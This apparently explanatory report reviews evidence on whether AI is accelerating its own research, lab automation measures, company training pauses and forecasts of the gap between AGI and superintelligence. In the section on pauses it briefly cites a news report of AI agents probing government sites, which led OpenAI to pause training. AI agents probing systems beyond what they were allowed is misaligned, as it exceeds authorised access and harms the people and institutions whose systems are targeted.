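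Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself. Their evidence supports this for the period as a whole, but less clearly for its end. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have brought a gain of 19 per cent, above the threshold. They expect each point to have a growing effect, because a small improvement in a model that can barely program helps researchers less than the same improvement in one that can run an experiment.

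The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculate. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means that total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less progress, and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

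### Better at research but not at everything else

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which AI needs to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which it needs for most economically valuable work. The feedback loop requires only narrow ability, so an AI that was very good at making training cheaper could keep speeding up its own progress while remaining a mediocre manager or doctor.

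Even if algorithms double in efficiency at shorter and shorter intervals, broad ability could level off. If the first doubling raises it by ten points, but each later one adds only half as much as the one before, the total gain can never exceed 20 points. This could happen if making algorithms more efficient didn't supply the data that other kinds of work require. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow progress to extend to other work that computers can check easily, such as mathematics and software, so it would still affect the economy.

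Ord raises a similar problem for predictions based on efficiency. An AI with unlimited computing power might still do badly at work whose quality nobody can measure. Even an infinite METR time horizon would mean only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR tests, and it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, but narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from a few examples and keep what they learned, which could help with almost every job.

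If progress did remain narrow, a company could have an intelligence explosion in algorithm design and still be far from superintelligence.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies now publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research, which Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues have collected.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
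| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

These figures are rising fast, but none of them measures the speed of AI progress directly. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may be writing longer programs or running more experiments that fail. Anthropic's finding that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026). Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

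Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two results are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work in no time at all and people did the rest as slowly as before, the company could do only

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as much. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the real gain could be larger, but shortages of chips and the length of training runs could make it smaller. This makes the share of work that AI leads a useful measure of automation but a poor measure of acceleration.

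Even estimates of time saved vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's researchers estimated about four times. Both figures depend on people's own judgement, and the two groups do different work with different models.

Better evidence would require companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, and how quickly their algorithms improve. Ord would also include how long each development round takes. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures, because an acceleration could begin inside a company before outsiders noticed it.

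### Slowing down on purpose

Governments could require safety measures before a company expanded its automated research, or limit how much AI's abilities could increase in a given period. Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

Political opposition might slow AI even without new rules of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance got at least 20 data-centre projects cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations would matter most if progress depended on more chips, and would do little to stop a software-driven explosion in existing data centres.

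Companies showed in 2026 that they could pause some of their own work. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

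These pauses were responses to security problems, and each company decided for itself when to stop. A pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be much harder to sustain. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a company that stopped for two weeks could let a rival that carried on gain the equivalent of 20 weeks of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop, in advance, ways of checking that everyone has stopped.

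## How long do forecasters expect the gaps to last?

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast has superintelligence arriving a little over two years after the first fairly general AI. Forecasters there give about a one in four chance that the gap will be shorter than nine months, and the same chance that it will be longer than about ten years. Other groups give quite different dates for AGI itself, partly because surveys ask about different kinds of AI and partly because people disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development.

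### What Metaculus asks for

Metaculus has one question about a "weakly general" AI and another about the "first general AI system". The October dates below come from Metaculus' list of questions as of 26 October 2026.

| Median forecast | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2028 | September 2027 |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | November 2030 |
| Difference | 4 years 2 months | 3 years 2 months |

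The weakly general AI doesn't need a body. An older copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests that a single system must pass. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation. It must correctly work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to in at least 90 per cent of cases. It must also score as well as a 75th-percentile student in the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

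Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the conditions for the first general AI system, which include a robot assembling a model Ferrari. But the other tests are harder too. The Turing test lasts two hours and allows pictures and audio, and the system must average at least 90 per cent on questions from many academic subjects. The three or four years between the two medians therefore don't measure the delay between desk work and physical work.

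Neither question closely matches an office job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the harder question requires robotics but doesn't test long projects or new scientific insights, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The easier question requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. That would be hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet, so a system with all the required abilities might still not qualify.

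A Metaculus question that only 35 people answered gives more direct evidence about the physical economy. These forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by about 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI. At that rate it would double in just under ten years, whereas Binder calculated that a fully automated economy could double in one or two. The forecasters apparently expect robots and factories to take more than five years to catch up with AGI, or never to speed up growth that much.

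### From AGI to superintelligence

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is a Metaculus question about the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence.

| Date | Forecasters | Median gap | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 42 months | 12 to 142 months |
| July 2025 | 320 | 30 months | 8 to 120 months |
| October 2026 | 357 | 28 months | 8 to 117 months |

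The median has fallen by a third since 2024, but in July 2025 Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) still showed a 12 per cent chance of a gap of more than 50 years.

The forecast gap also depends on the kind of superintelligence. In October 2025, the median gap was 33 months for a superintelligent AI but 22 months for a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. The difference may arise partly because different people answered the two questions, but an oracle should also be easier to build than a system that has to carry out plans as well.

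The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a faster path in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027 and, in the faster of the two endings, becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The gap is short because AI automates AI research. The scenario describes one possible path, so its dates aren't median forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, the project put the chance of superhuman AI programmers arriving in 2027 at only about 25 per cent.

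### Why medians can't be subtracted

Adding or subtracting medians can give a badly wrong answer. For example, adding Metaculus' median gap of 28 months to its median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before its median date for a system that can assemble a model car. This doesn't show that forecasters expect superintelligence to come before such a system.

Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

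| | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| Second future | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| Third future | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |
| Median | 2032 | 2037 | 1 year |

The median gap between AGI and superintelligence is one year. Subtracting the median AGI date from the median superintelligence date gives five years, but no future in the table has that gap. The two median dates come from different futures, the AGI date from the second and the superintelligence date from the third.

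Averages don't have this problem. In the example, the average dates are four years and eight months apart, which is also the average gap. But an average date makes no sense if AGI might never arrive, whereas a median exists as long as AGI is more than 50 per cent likely to arrive. Forecasters who want to know the gap should therefore ask about it directly, as casens did.

Comparing medians from different questions is even less reliable when different people answered them. About 1,800 people have forecast the date of weakly general AI, but only 357 have forecast the gap between that and superintelligence. Those who expect superintelligence soon may be more interested in the second question.

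### Every task and every job

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be better than people at every task by 2047, and the same chance of the full automation of every occupation by 2116.

The 69-year difference is strange because an occupation is just a collection of tasks. It also can't be a forecast of how far robots will lag behind chatbots, because "every task" already includes physical work such as plumbing. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions. The first explanation is doubtful because the survey's instructions were to consider what machines could do rather than what society would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

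Another pair of answers supports the second explanation. The researchers gave a 25 per cent chance that machines would be better at every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5 per cent chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though a machine that was better at every task would also be better at AI research. Thinking of a particular job probably reminds people of difficulties they overlook when thinking about "tasks" in general. We should therefore be wary of any single date from this survey, including the often-quoted 2047.

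### A stricter definition of AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when AGI would exist. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

Its definition of AGI leaves out physical work but is otherwise demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, so an AI that did every office job only as well as the average employee would not qualify. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and AGI counts as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it has.

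The medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the typical expert gave an 80 per cent chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore not 50 per cent but roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40 per cent. To reach 50 per cent overall, we need the year by which the conditional chance is 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5 per cent. The experts put the 50 per cent point at 2050 and the 75 per cent point at 2065, so the answer is about 2057. This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of different questions.

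The same calculation gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Yet on average the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as the invention of agriculture. Many of them must therefore think that AI could transform society without meeting this definition of AGI.

### Definitions or beliefs?

The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is about 20 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median for AGI. Different definitions could explain some of this difference. The institute's standard is easier to meet because it doesn't require a robot, but harder because the system has to beat excellent professionals in every office occupation.

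The effect of forecasters' beliefs is clearer when different groups use the same definition. 80,000 Hours gives forecasts from three groups that all used Metaculus' definition, including its robot requirement.

| Forecasters | When they answered | 25 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | Late 2040s |
| Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 |
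| Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | March 2028 |

The dates differ by about 20 years even though the definition doesn't change. Much of the difference is probably due to when the forecasters answered, because ChatGPT came out between the first two forecasts. Samotsvety and the Metaculus users are also unusually interested in AI, and people who already expect rapid progress may be more likely to join such groups.

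Disagreement about the gap between AGI and superintelligence seems to come even more from differing beliefs. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022, an earlier version of his 2024 paper) cites a 2016 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. A 2022 survey had similar preliminary results. Metaculus' forecast implies a chance of a little under half. Its gap begins with weakly general AI, an easier milestone than human-level AI, so the Metaculus gap should be longer if definitions were the only difference. The Metaculus forecasters must therefore expect faster progress after that point, perhaps because they have seen what newer models can do.

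*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) looks for the reasons behind such differences. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. All were given the same definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace until the process no longer needs people. Most expected AI to progress from helping with code to developing AI by itself, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

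Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while more of the academics saw major obstacles. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

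The company researchers' views deserve weight because they had watched the technology improve from the inside. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, and the companies have financial reasons to encourage that belief. The academics faced pressure too, since some thought colleagues would regard them as cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues didn't choose their sample at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews are useful for the arguments people gave, but we can't tell from them what share of AI researchers holds each view.

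### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of particular AI abilities have often been too pessimistic. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. A year later they expected it in 2025, but 80,000 Hours thinks AI could definitely do it by 2024. The researchers' date for machines that are better than humans at every task also moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys.

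A newer forecast also looks too low. In a spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

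It isn't clear whose forecasts deserve the most trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and experts in those subjects did about equally well overall. AI company leaders foresaw recent progress better than most people, but 80,000 Hours notes that they have usually been too optimistic.

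Forecasts of AGI also change quickly. In 2020, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was about 50 years away. By February 2025 the median was April 2030. It had moved later, to September 2032, by March 2026, and was November 2030 by October 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin (2026) describes recording a video about why experts' timelines had got longer, but opinion began to shift back before he published it. When a median can move by about two years within 12 months, we shouldn't read much into a difference of a year or two between groups.

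Nobody can yet score forecasts of the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because the gap hasn't started under any of these definitions. Good forecasts of next year's benchmark scores are only weak evidence that someone can predict the gap's length, which depends on whether progress will speed up. Past acceleration is a poor guide to that. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that fitted accelerating world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.
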